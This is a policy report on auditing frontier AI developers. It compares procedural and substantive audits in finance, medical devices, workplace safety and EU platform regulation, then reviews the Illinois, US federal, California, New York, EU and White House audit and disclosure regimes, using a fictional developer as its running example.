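Other industries have been deciding for much longer when it is enough to check a company's procedures. Financial auditors must check the figures as well as the procedures behind them. A certifier of breast implants concentrated on the maker's procedures and missed a fraud. In California, researchers measured how injuries changed after inspectors visited randomly chosen workplaces. In the European Union, auditors of online platforms have had to judge compliance with duties that had no measurable definition, which is probably the closest parallel to AI.

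### Financial auditing

A financial auditor judges whether a company's accounts contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or omission large enough to influence someone who relies on the accounts. Suppose the accounts show that customers owe the company £40 million. The auditor can collect two types of evidence about that figure. A test of controls checks whether the company's own precautions worked. If a manager is supposed to match every invoice to a delivery note, the auditor checks a sample of invoices for the notes and the manager's approval. A substantive procedure checks the figure directly, for example by asking customers how much they owe.

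In finance, "substantive" describes the evidence, not who wrote the standard. Auditors use both tests of controls and substantive procedures to help decide whether the accounts follow accounting rules that the company did not write. By the definitions used for AI developers, the whole financial audit is therefore substantive, including the review of paperwork.

The international standard ISA 330 covers how auditors choose between these procedures. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 330* (2022), the Irish regulator's version, requires the auditor to match the nature, timing and extent of the work to the risk of misstatement in each part of the accounts. If controls over sales work well, the auditor can usually do less direct checking of sales. But according to AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, the Australian text of the guidance, the auditor must still perform substantive procedures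 for every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, whatever the assessed risk.

One reason, given in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, is that the auditor's assessment of risk is a judgement and may miss something. Another is that managers can override controls. Suppose the chief executive invents a £5 million sale, has someone forge a delivery note, and orders the manager to approve the invoice. The invoice passes the test of controls because the paperwork is complete. The auditor discovers the fraud by writing to the supposed customer, who has never heard of the sale.

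A similar minimum would make sense for AI. The auditor of Larkfield, the fictional developer, would attack the biological-weapons filter every year, even if records showed that staff had installed it on time and checked it every month. The auditor would find the results much harder to interpret than a financial auditor would. Accounting rules define what counts as a sale, and a customer or a bank can confirm a figure independently, but no outsider holds a second record of how dangerous Larkfield's model is. Accounts also mostly describe the past year, whereas judging a model safe enough means predicting what people will do with it.

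### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company that sold silicone breast implants across Europe. EU law required implant makers to use a notified body, an organisation authorised to check that manufacturers meet the legal requirements. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case* (2017), PIP appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, the procedures by which it designed, made and checked its products. TÜV also carried out factory inspections.

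In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone, which Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) describes as a low-grade substitute for medical-grade silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, had them removed. By then PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, she argued that TÜV could have detected the fraud by reviewing PIP's business records properly, making unannounced visits and testing the products.

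The German courts referred the case, Schmitt (C-219/15), to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general obligation to do any of those three things. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, explain that the court recognised that the purpose of the notified body's role was to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages from it. A French court had already found TÜV liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, while the German courts had rejected such claims.

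The exception for suspicious evidence is weak because it makes auditors look more closely only once there are signs of a problem, and they have no general duty to make the checks most likely to reveal those signs. A dishonest manufacturer can prepare for an announced visit and control which papers the auditor sees. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the judgment left people unsure whether unannounced audits were necessary. The EU has since replaced the directive with a regulation that requires them.

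PIP used industrial silicone in breach of the rules it claimed to follow, so an auditor could have exposed it without writing a stricter standard. The case therefore doesn't prove that checking procedures is useless, although people often cite it that way. TÜV lacked evidence that PIP could not stage, such as a laboratory test of an implant taken from a hospital shelf. The system logs provided that kind of evidence in the case of Larkfield's late filter.

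A developer could deceive an auditor in a similar way by submitting one model for testing and selling another. An auditor with enough access can guard against this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the tested model with that of the model customers use. A laboratory that has identified the material in an implant can then look up whether that material is approved. There is no AI equivalent of medical-grade silicone, so an auditor who has confirmed that Larkfield sells the tested model still has to work out whether that model is safe.

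### Certified safety systems and random inspections

Employers can pay a private certifier to check their safety-management system, the written arrangements for finding hazards, training workers and investigating accidents. The main international standard is ISO 45001. The employer sets many of its own safety targets, and the certifier checks that the system meets the standard and that people use it. An outside body writes the standard, but the standard mostly covers how an employer manages safety, so certification is much like a procedural audit.

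Employers decide for themselves whether to get a certificate, which makes it difficult to measure whether certificates prevent injuries. Suppose certified factories have three injuries a year for every 100 workers and uncertified factories have five. The certificate may not have caused any of that difference, because the certified factories may already have had three injuries per 100 workers before they applied. Comparing each factory with its own past removes part of this problem. But a company that decides to seek a certificate may also hire a better safety manager in the same year, and the comparison would then count the manager's effect as the certificate's.

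Random inspections avoid most of this difficulty. California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which gave researchers a natural experiment. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared how injuries changed over time at 409 inspected workplaces and at 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. All belonged to single-site companies, according to *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard).

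In testimony to the US Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected companies had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The researchers found no discernible harm to the companies' survival, sales or credit ratings, and no effect on employment or wages. Costs fell by a larger proportion than injuries, possibly because inspections prevented a larger share of serious injuries than of minor ones.

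These inspections were substantive, since an official visited each workplace and compared its conditions with rules that the employer had not written. The study is strong evidence that such visits reduce injuries compared with no visit. It does not show that they work better than certification, because the researchers did not assign any workplaces to be certified. It also can't separate the effect of finding hazards from the effect of possible fines, which most auditors of AI developers have no power to impose.

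Researchers could hardly repeat the study with AI developers. Injuries are frequent enough to count, and California has plenty of workplaces. At the Seoul summit, only sixteen companies agreed to write safety frameworks. If each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, there would be 0.16 catastrophes a year on average. Reducing that by 9% would prevent

0.16 × 0.09 = 0.0144 catastrophes a year,

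or about one every 70 years. No study could detect the difference in time to be useful. Researchers would have to count lesser failures instead, such as filters left off or tests finished late, and argue that fewer of those means less danger.

### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of them to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether it has complied. According to the text reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor's opinion must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any opinion other than "positive" must include recommended measures and a timetable. The first nineteen services published their reports in late 2024.

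On paper these are substantive audits, since legislators wrote the duties. But many of the duties use words such as "timely" or "frequently" without giving a number. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out how to perform the audits, requires platforms to give auditors the benchmarks that the platforms use to monitor their own compliance. Auditors should base their criteria on this information. If a platform met its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks about the benchmark, the auditor should give a "positive with comments" opinion.

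Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reports that Facebook's auditor, the accounting firm EY, copied the text of the law as its criteria and added the company's definitions where they existed. Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. It counted a user as "frequently" providing illegal content after seven infringements in a year, and the penalty was a 24-hour block. Under its contract with Facebook, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Larkfield's auditor had reported that the word "repeatedly" was too vague to audit, but EY accepted Facebook's numbers, and its audit became largely procedural.

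Holznagel argues that the regulation allows auditors to use a platform's metrics but not its interpretation of the law, because Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the DSA itself. That seems right, since an auditor who adopts the company's definition of "timely" can only report whether the company met its own deadline. Still, the disclosure was useful because the public could see and criticise the company's numbers.

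*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared four of the first reports and found that auditors tested the same duties in very different ways.

| Duty | YouTube (auditor: EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Could not establish that the options had worked throughout the year |
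| Show no ads based on profiling to users known to be minors | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users stated; Meta showed no ads to those it identified as minors | Left TikTok's ability to determine age unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
| Do not target ads using profiles built on sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not select sensitive categories | Relied on contracts that made another party responsible for the data | Tested whether the system blocked ads containing forbidden keywords |

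An auditor could complete every check in the last row without learning whether the advertising system had inferred someone's illness from the videos they watched. Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube received positive ones for claims with no supporting statistics. If other auditors learn from this, they will be less candid about what they could not establish.

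Even an audit that checks what users see can fail to detect that it is false. Solarova and colleagues cite earlier research that found TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that explanations were present would have passed these explanations.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) contain the duties that most resemble an AI safety framework. Platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to public health or elections, and take effective measures to reduce them. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all nineteen first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked procedure. They looked for a documented process, a link between each risk and a countermeasure,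 and paperwork that matched the law's formal requirements.

Platforms must also assess the risks of a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a "critical impact". Auditors recommended that AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search adopt clearer internal policies on when to make such an assessment. They avoided judging whether any particular feature should already have had one, since they would have had to decide what counts as critical. EY went further in its YouTube report and declined to give any assurance about the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platform's algorithms.

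In the second round, verdicts depended heavily on what the auditor had to decide. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) reports that 87% of opinions on the duty to keep risk-assessment documents for three years were positive without comments. On the duty to reduce the risks themselves, only 30% were. Another 43% were positive with comments, which KPMG attributes to the law's broad and subjective wording, and in 17% of cases auditors could not reach a conclusion.

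Across all duties, positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG, which audits some of these platforms, describes this as steady improvement. The platforms probably improved their documentation, but these percentages exclude duties on which auditors gave no opinion, and a platform can also get a better result by adjusting its benchmarks.

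### When auditors decline to judge

Many of the missing opinions concern duties that the European Commission was investigating. An industry group whose members include EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO advised auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases, because the Commission might have evidence the auditors had not seen. In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. As a result, the public gets no independent judgement on many of the duties where it has most reason to want one.

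FTI Consulting, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), instead gave negative opinions on X's handling of systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but could not produce it. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI also objected that X had treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk, and had not assessed whether it might also create risk.

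X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO withheld its conclusions on duties under investigation, and according to KPMG's analysis, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty in the second round. The DSA lets platforms choose their auditors, so X broke no rule by switching. Letting AI developers select and pay their own auditors carries the same risk that a developer will replace an auditor after rejecting its recommendations.

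According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), auditors in the third round still declined to judge duties that were under investigation. Deloitte excluded seven potential risks from its audit of the online shop Shein. But FTI again reached adverse conclusions. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", and FTI found the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough.

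Child protection may now be easier to audit, because the Commission published guidelines in July 2025. Most platforms compare their practices with the guidelines, and KPMG expects the guidelines to become auditors' main benchmark. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI rejected this argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. FTI had made that judgement before, but the guidelines make it easier for a more cautious auditor to do the same.

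These audits closely resemble audits of AI developers in that the auditors examine changing software, the duties concern open-ended risks, and the audited company chooses the auditor. KPMG could not confirm that TikTok's controls had worked all year, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

Platforms, however, are easier to observe from outside. Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors simulate users and record how the algorithms respond. For example, an auditor could run accounts that behave like a 15-year-old's and see which ads appear. This would work for a chatbot's public filter, but not for a model that a developer uses only internally. Under the DSA, the European Commission can also fine companies regardless of what their auditors conclude. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency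 duties.

### What a procedural audit can establish by itself

A procedural audit can be demanding. Albert says most of FTI's criticisms of X concern procedural failures, and a missing risk assessment is worth exposing even if nobody can say how large the risk is. The prospect of an audit also helps. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and sometimes told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers.

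Evidence from other industries gives two reasons not to treat a clean procedural audit as proof of safety. PIP's certifier relied on evidence the company could stage, a problem that direct testing would have solved without a new standard. Many DSA auditors relied on definitions the platforms had supplied, so more testing would only have shown more precisely whether the platforms met their own definitions. An AI auditor who reads Larkfield's records and accepts its threshold of 70 has both problems.

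These cases do not show how often procedural audits fail, because PIP is famous for going wrong, while frauds that certifiers deter never reach court. No study here randomly assigned companies to procedural or substantive audits, so the cases also cannot show how much safety a company gains by adding substantive audits to procedural ones. They do support the minimum that financial auditors already accept, which is to test the important things directly even when the controls look good.

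## What do current laws, bills and agreements require auditors to check?

Illinois is the first US state to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor. The audit is mostly procedural, and the requirement takes effect in 2028. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require both procedural and substantive audits. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to disclose how they manage risk but do not require audits. The European Union relies on outside evaluators that developers choose, and since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to test models itself. Six companies accepted outside auditing in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement, but did not agree on the standards auditors should apply.

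The table is current as of December 2026. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that the federal government would license to assess developers.

| Instrument and status | Criterion | Evidence | Frequency | Publication | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (signed; audits from 2028) | Section 10 of the act, which includes keeping to the developer's own framework | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Yearly | Summary and redacted report | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
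| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | The developer's own framework | Materials, records, staff and systems | Yearly | Summary and redacted report | $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (bill) | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Materials, records, staff and systems | At least every six months | Summary and redacted report | $1 million per violation per day, but nothing for a poor result |
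| California's SB 53 (in force) | No audit | The developer's own reports | No audit | Framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | No audit | The developer's own reports | No audit | Framework and a report on each new model | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, in use) | Risk limits that the developer sets and justifies | Fresh tests by outside evaluators | For each model, with exceptions | Summaries, where they help to reduce risk | None under the code itself |
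| EU AI Act, Commission evaluations (possible since August 2026) | The act's duties on systemic risk | Documents and access to the model | When the Commission decides | No general duty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord (voluntary, signed September 2026) | No technical criterion | The company's internal controls | No binding schedule | No binding duty | None |

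### What the Illinois auditor checks

Law firms describe the Illinois audit differently. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* says the audit checks whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks, which would make it purely procedural. DLA Piper (2026) writes of audits of AI models, which sounds more like testing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, list the law's obligations and then describe an audit of developers' "compliance", which could mean compliance with the whole act.

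The statute fits none of these exactly. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section requires a large developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, so the auditor does have to check whether the company kept its own promises. But it contains several other duties. The developer must:

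- review the framework every year, and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days
- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk
- send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

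The audit does not cover safety incident reporting, whistleblower protection or state registration, because those requirements are in other sections. Section 10 does not require the auditor to test a model.

Legislators wrote these duties, so the auditor is partly applying a standard from outside the company, but that standard mostly applies to documents. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use. Larkfield's framework of three promises would fail because it does not mention security or internal use. Larkfield could fix that by adding a few pages, without changing its biological threshold of 70.

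The Illinois audit comes closest to a judgement about safety when the auditor checks compliance with the ban on misleading statements. Suppose Larkfield's website claims that its filter stops "virtually all" dangerous requests, while the company's own tests show that one in ten gets through. The auditor can report the claim as misleading without deciding what failure rate would be tolerable. A claim that the biological risk is "very low" would be harder to check, because the auditor would have to estimate the risk and decide what "very low" means. The act excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, so a cautious auditor might check only that Larkfield had some sensible basis for the claim.

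The audit applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. From 1 January 2028, these companies must have a compliant framework and hire an auditor. An auditor who started that week would have almost no record of compliance with the law to examine. The act sets no deadline for finishing the report, so the first published results may come well after January.

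### Substantial compliance and internal controls

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10. The act does not define the phrase, which in ordinary legal use means meeting the important requirements despite minor failures. The report must also describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements.

Suppose Larkfield's auditor checks 50 requirements and finds one breach, the filter that started 22 days late for business customers. Larkfield met 98% of the requirements but broke the one that mattered most for a model above the threshold. The auditor could report substantial compliance and list the late filter as a material deviation, or decide that a failure this serious rules out substantial compliance. Either conclusion seems consistent with the text, so readers will probably learn more from the list of deviations than from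 the overall verdict.

A finding of substantial compliance would not protect Larkfield from a fine, because the penalty clause covers any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", without the word "substantially". Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the size of the fine depends on how severe the violation was. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the published finding may worry the company more than the fine.

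The auditor must also make a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior people to be responsible for implementation and given them enough power. Suppose Larkfield has a safety officer who signs the filter checklist, but the head of products can launch a model without the signature. No promise in the framework forbids this, but the control is weak and the auditor should report it. That requires some idea of what a good control looks like, which the act does not supply. The assessment also covers how contractors carry out the rules, which is useful, as Anthropic's lapse with its contractors' chats shows.

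Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards are well established for audits of company accounts but not for audits of AI developers, so two auditors could examine the same company to quite different depths.

The act may be weakest on access. The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company has published. These materials would probably include system logs, which is where Larkfield's auditor found the late filter. The act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test a model. The company may also forbid the auditor to take notes or copy documents, and may require all reading to take place on its premises.

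Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and give the reasons for the redactions. This goes further than Anthropic's voluntary yearly review, which can stay private. State officials, like the public, are entitled only to the redacted copy. Legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because another clause exempts those from freedom of information requests when officials hold them, but the act does not explain how officials would get them.

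### Two audits in one federal bill

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, separates procedural from substantive audits more clearly than any other instrument here. Every large frontier developer would need a yearly compliance audit, and very large ones would also need an adequacy assessment from an IVO. A company has to meet both size tests, which cover the previous 36 months.

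| | Revenue over 36 months | Spending on AI development over 36 months | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Compliance audit and adequacy assessment |

The spending test covers companies that Illinois would miss. A new laboratory that spent $1.2 billion over three years and earned $60 million would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. However, the adequacy assessment applies only to companies that meet both tests, so it would miss some large ones. If Larkfield had spent $15 billion and earned $4 billion, it would avoid the assessment even if its models were as dangerous as any other company's.

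The compliance audit copies much of the Illinois wording, including the parts on substantial compliance, material deviations and the assessment of internal controls. The auditor would check compliance only with the developer's published framework, which is a narrower criterion than in Illinois. But the auditor would have better access, with a right to see "personnel" and "systems" as well as materials, and so could interview Larkfield's engineers or repeat its biological test.

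Penalties would also be heavier. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the maximum as $1 million per violation per day. Larkfield's filter was missing for 22 days, so the most it could owe is

22 × $1 million = $22 million,

compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

The bill directs a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, which could prevent developers from writing weak ones. If those rules required a filter to meet a particular failure rate, Larkfield would have to write that rate into its framework, and the compliance auditor would check it. If the rules only listed subjects to cover, as the Illinois act does, Larkfield could still choose its own limits.

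### How the adequacy assessment would work

An IVO would judge whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough to keep risk at an acceptable level, which the bill defines by weighing a model's benefits against its dangers. The assessment would cover both released models and those the developer uses only internally. It would continue all year, with a report at least every six months.

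Each report must give the period covered, the materials reviewed, the methods used and any limits on the IVO's access. It must set out every deficiency the IVO found and recommend corrections. A senior person at the IVO has to certify that the report leaves out nothing material and that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest. The final report goes to the government and the developer at the same time.

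The developer also has less power to obstruct an IVO than a compliance auditor. It can impose the same restrictions on a compliance auditor as in Illinois, such as a ban on taking notes, but its restrictions on an IVO must be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The bill does not require the IVO to run new tests on a model. Whether the IVO runs any would depend on the methods in its plan, which the government would have to approve.

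Suppose Larkfield had grown large enough to need an assessment, and the IVO found that its filter missed one determined attacker in ten. The IVO would recommend a better filter, and Larkfield would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. It might reply that it planned to retrain the filter next year. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Larkfield would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the main findings with the IVO's opinion, and publish the report with redactions.

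Larkfield could then leave the filter as it was without an automatic fine. The bill penalises a developer that fails to hire an IVO, withholds access, misses a report or misrepresents something in its reply, but not one that has inadequate safeguards or rejects a recommendation. The Under Secretary's regulations may specify when developers must take corrective action, which could close part of this gap.

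The government's strongest power applies only in an emergency. If the IVO decides that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, and defying the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day. If a filter were too weak but posed no imminent danger, the government would have to rely mostly on publicity.

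The bill deals well with findings that go out of date. If new information or a change to a model invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the IVO must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that an audit's conclusion should lapse when one of its assumptions fails.

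The bill could cause confusion about who checks whether a very large developer followed its framework. The summary that the developer sends to the government must include the IVO's finding on this question, but the list of what the IVO must assess covers only adequacy, and the developer would also have a separate compliance auditor. If Larkfield's IVO and compliance auditor interpreted "repeatedly" differently, one could find a breach where the other found none, and the bill has no procedure for settling the disagreement.

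### Will the bill pass, and would the Illinois audit survive it?

The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and neither appears to have voted on it. OpenAI has supported the bill only in part. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

They would do so in a different Congress, since Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The bill may also have competition. Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting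 his own bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party auditing. That would probably have ended Illinois's audits before the first one took place. In November, Trahan published a revised outline that would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does. The revised bill had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

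It is hard to tell whether the Illinois audit would count as more protective than the federal one. The Illinois auditor checks more duties than the federal compliance auditor would, but has weaker rights of access, and the Illinois fines are smaller. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. A court might keep some Illinois duties and strike out others if it compared the two laws clause by clause, but it would have to keep or reject the entire audit if it compared them as a whole.

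Under the Illinois act, developers can choose to comply by meeting the requirements of a federal law instead, if state officials have designated that law as an acceptable substitute. The federal law must be at least substantially equivalent and must require independent audits, so a law that requires only disclosure would not qualify.

Federal officials might also challenge the Illinois act without a new law. Under an executive order of December 2025, the Justice Department has a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.

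### Disclosure without an auditor

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act as laws that require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. DLA Piper finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar, except that Illinois requires an audit.

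Large developers in California must publish a framework and comply with it. They must describe how they use outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks. They must also report how much outside evaluators were involved with each new model, though a company could truthfully report that it used none.

Without an auditor, the duty to comply is harder to enforce. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but only if someone discovers the breach. Larkfield's late filter caused no known injury, and its signed checklist showed that everything was in order. Unless an engineer came forward, the attorney general would have had no reason to ask for the system logs. A breach that leads to a serious incident is easier to discover because developers must report such incidents, but by then the harm may already have happened.

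An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly independent audit, but lawmakers removed the clause before the act reached its final form, leaving a law much closer to California's. Illinois legislators then adopted the audit requirement New York had dropped. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state's Senate and 110 to 0 in its House. The audit remained contentious with some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary, but few legislators of either party opposed it.

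### Outside evaluation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. The Act does not require frontier developers to have a yearly independent audit, although the EU already requires large online platforms to have one.

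The code's safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own testing. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment, or if the developer searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

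Both exceptions are understandable, since there are few qualified evaluators and many models are minor updates. But the exception for comparable models could let a developer carry a mistake about one model forward to its successors without any new outside check.

Even when outsiders test a model, the signatory that developed it defines the acceptable level of risk. It must justify that limit to the Commission's AI Office, which could object to a poor argument. If an outside team tested Larkfield's model, the evidence would be independent, but Larkfield would compare the score with a limit it had set itself.

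The Commission's power to evaluate models, which it gained on 2 August 2026, is more clearly substantive. It can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts as evaluators, and it can request access through the model's ordinary interface or by deeper means, including the source code. The developer neither chooses nor pays these evaluators, so they don't have the incentive that worries people about the auditors of online platforms.

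The Commission can also act on what it finds. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model, and the fines are on a different scale from those in the United States. A developer with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could face a fine of up to

€20 billion × 0.03 = €600 million.

Neither the act nor the code sets a numerical limit on risk, however. If the Commission's experts found that Larkfield's filter failed one time in ten, officials would still have to argue that this was too often. Detailed guidance would probably help, as with the Commission's guidelines on child protection for online platforms.

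### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. It provides for four layers of oversight, including internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

The accord contains no technical criterion. It does not set a capability threshold, choose a test or state how much risk is acceptable.

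Each signatory could therefore settle for a procedural audit against its own framework. If auditors used their own standards, six companies might each face a different standard, and the public could not easily compare the results. A signatory that wanted to give the accord more substance could have its auditor apply Section 10 of the Illinois act now, a year before the state requires it, and publish the report.

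## Should procedural audits come first?

Procedural audits can begin sooner than substantive ones because the leading AI developers already have frameworks to audit against. That is a good reason to start procedural audits now, but a much weaker reason to delay outside tests of models and safeguards. Waiting makes the most sense for binding limits on risk, because nobody yet knows how to set them well.

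### The case for starting with compliance

No published text appears to make the whole case for putting procedural audits first, but several make parts of it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to a full programme. It proposes that large developers hire an outsider every year to audit their compliance with safety requirements, including their own frameworks. It would also require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models before release, but only once CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity".

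Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that compliance is much easier to check. A professor can see at a glance whether a student has answered the question, but judging the argument takes more work. King also opposes writing today's technical standards into law, because advances in models will soon make them outdated. But he supports the FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress that would require both procedural and substantive audits.

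California's approach adds to the case for putting procedural audits first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its advice on the principle "trust but verify", and the state's disclosure law, SB 53, followed later that year. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by a team led by Scott Singer, describes the problem as an evidence dilemma. If lawmakers act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later.

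Together, these arguments rest on four premises:

1. An auditor needs a settled criterion to compare a company against.
2. Safety frameworks supply a criterion now, and technical standards do not.
3. Procedural audits produce the information, access and trained auditors that substantive audits will need.
4. Delaying substantive audits does less harm than imposing standards too early.

"Trust but verify" supports only some of this. Ziosi and her co-authors want government bodies to verify companies' claims about risks and about how well their safety practices work. Checking whether a filter works as well as a company claims goes beyond checking whether the company installed it on time. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, quotes the California report's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient". In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate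 As A Federal Standard* (2025), ARI argues that without outside verification, California may enforce its law only in egregious cases.

### Testing without a settled standard

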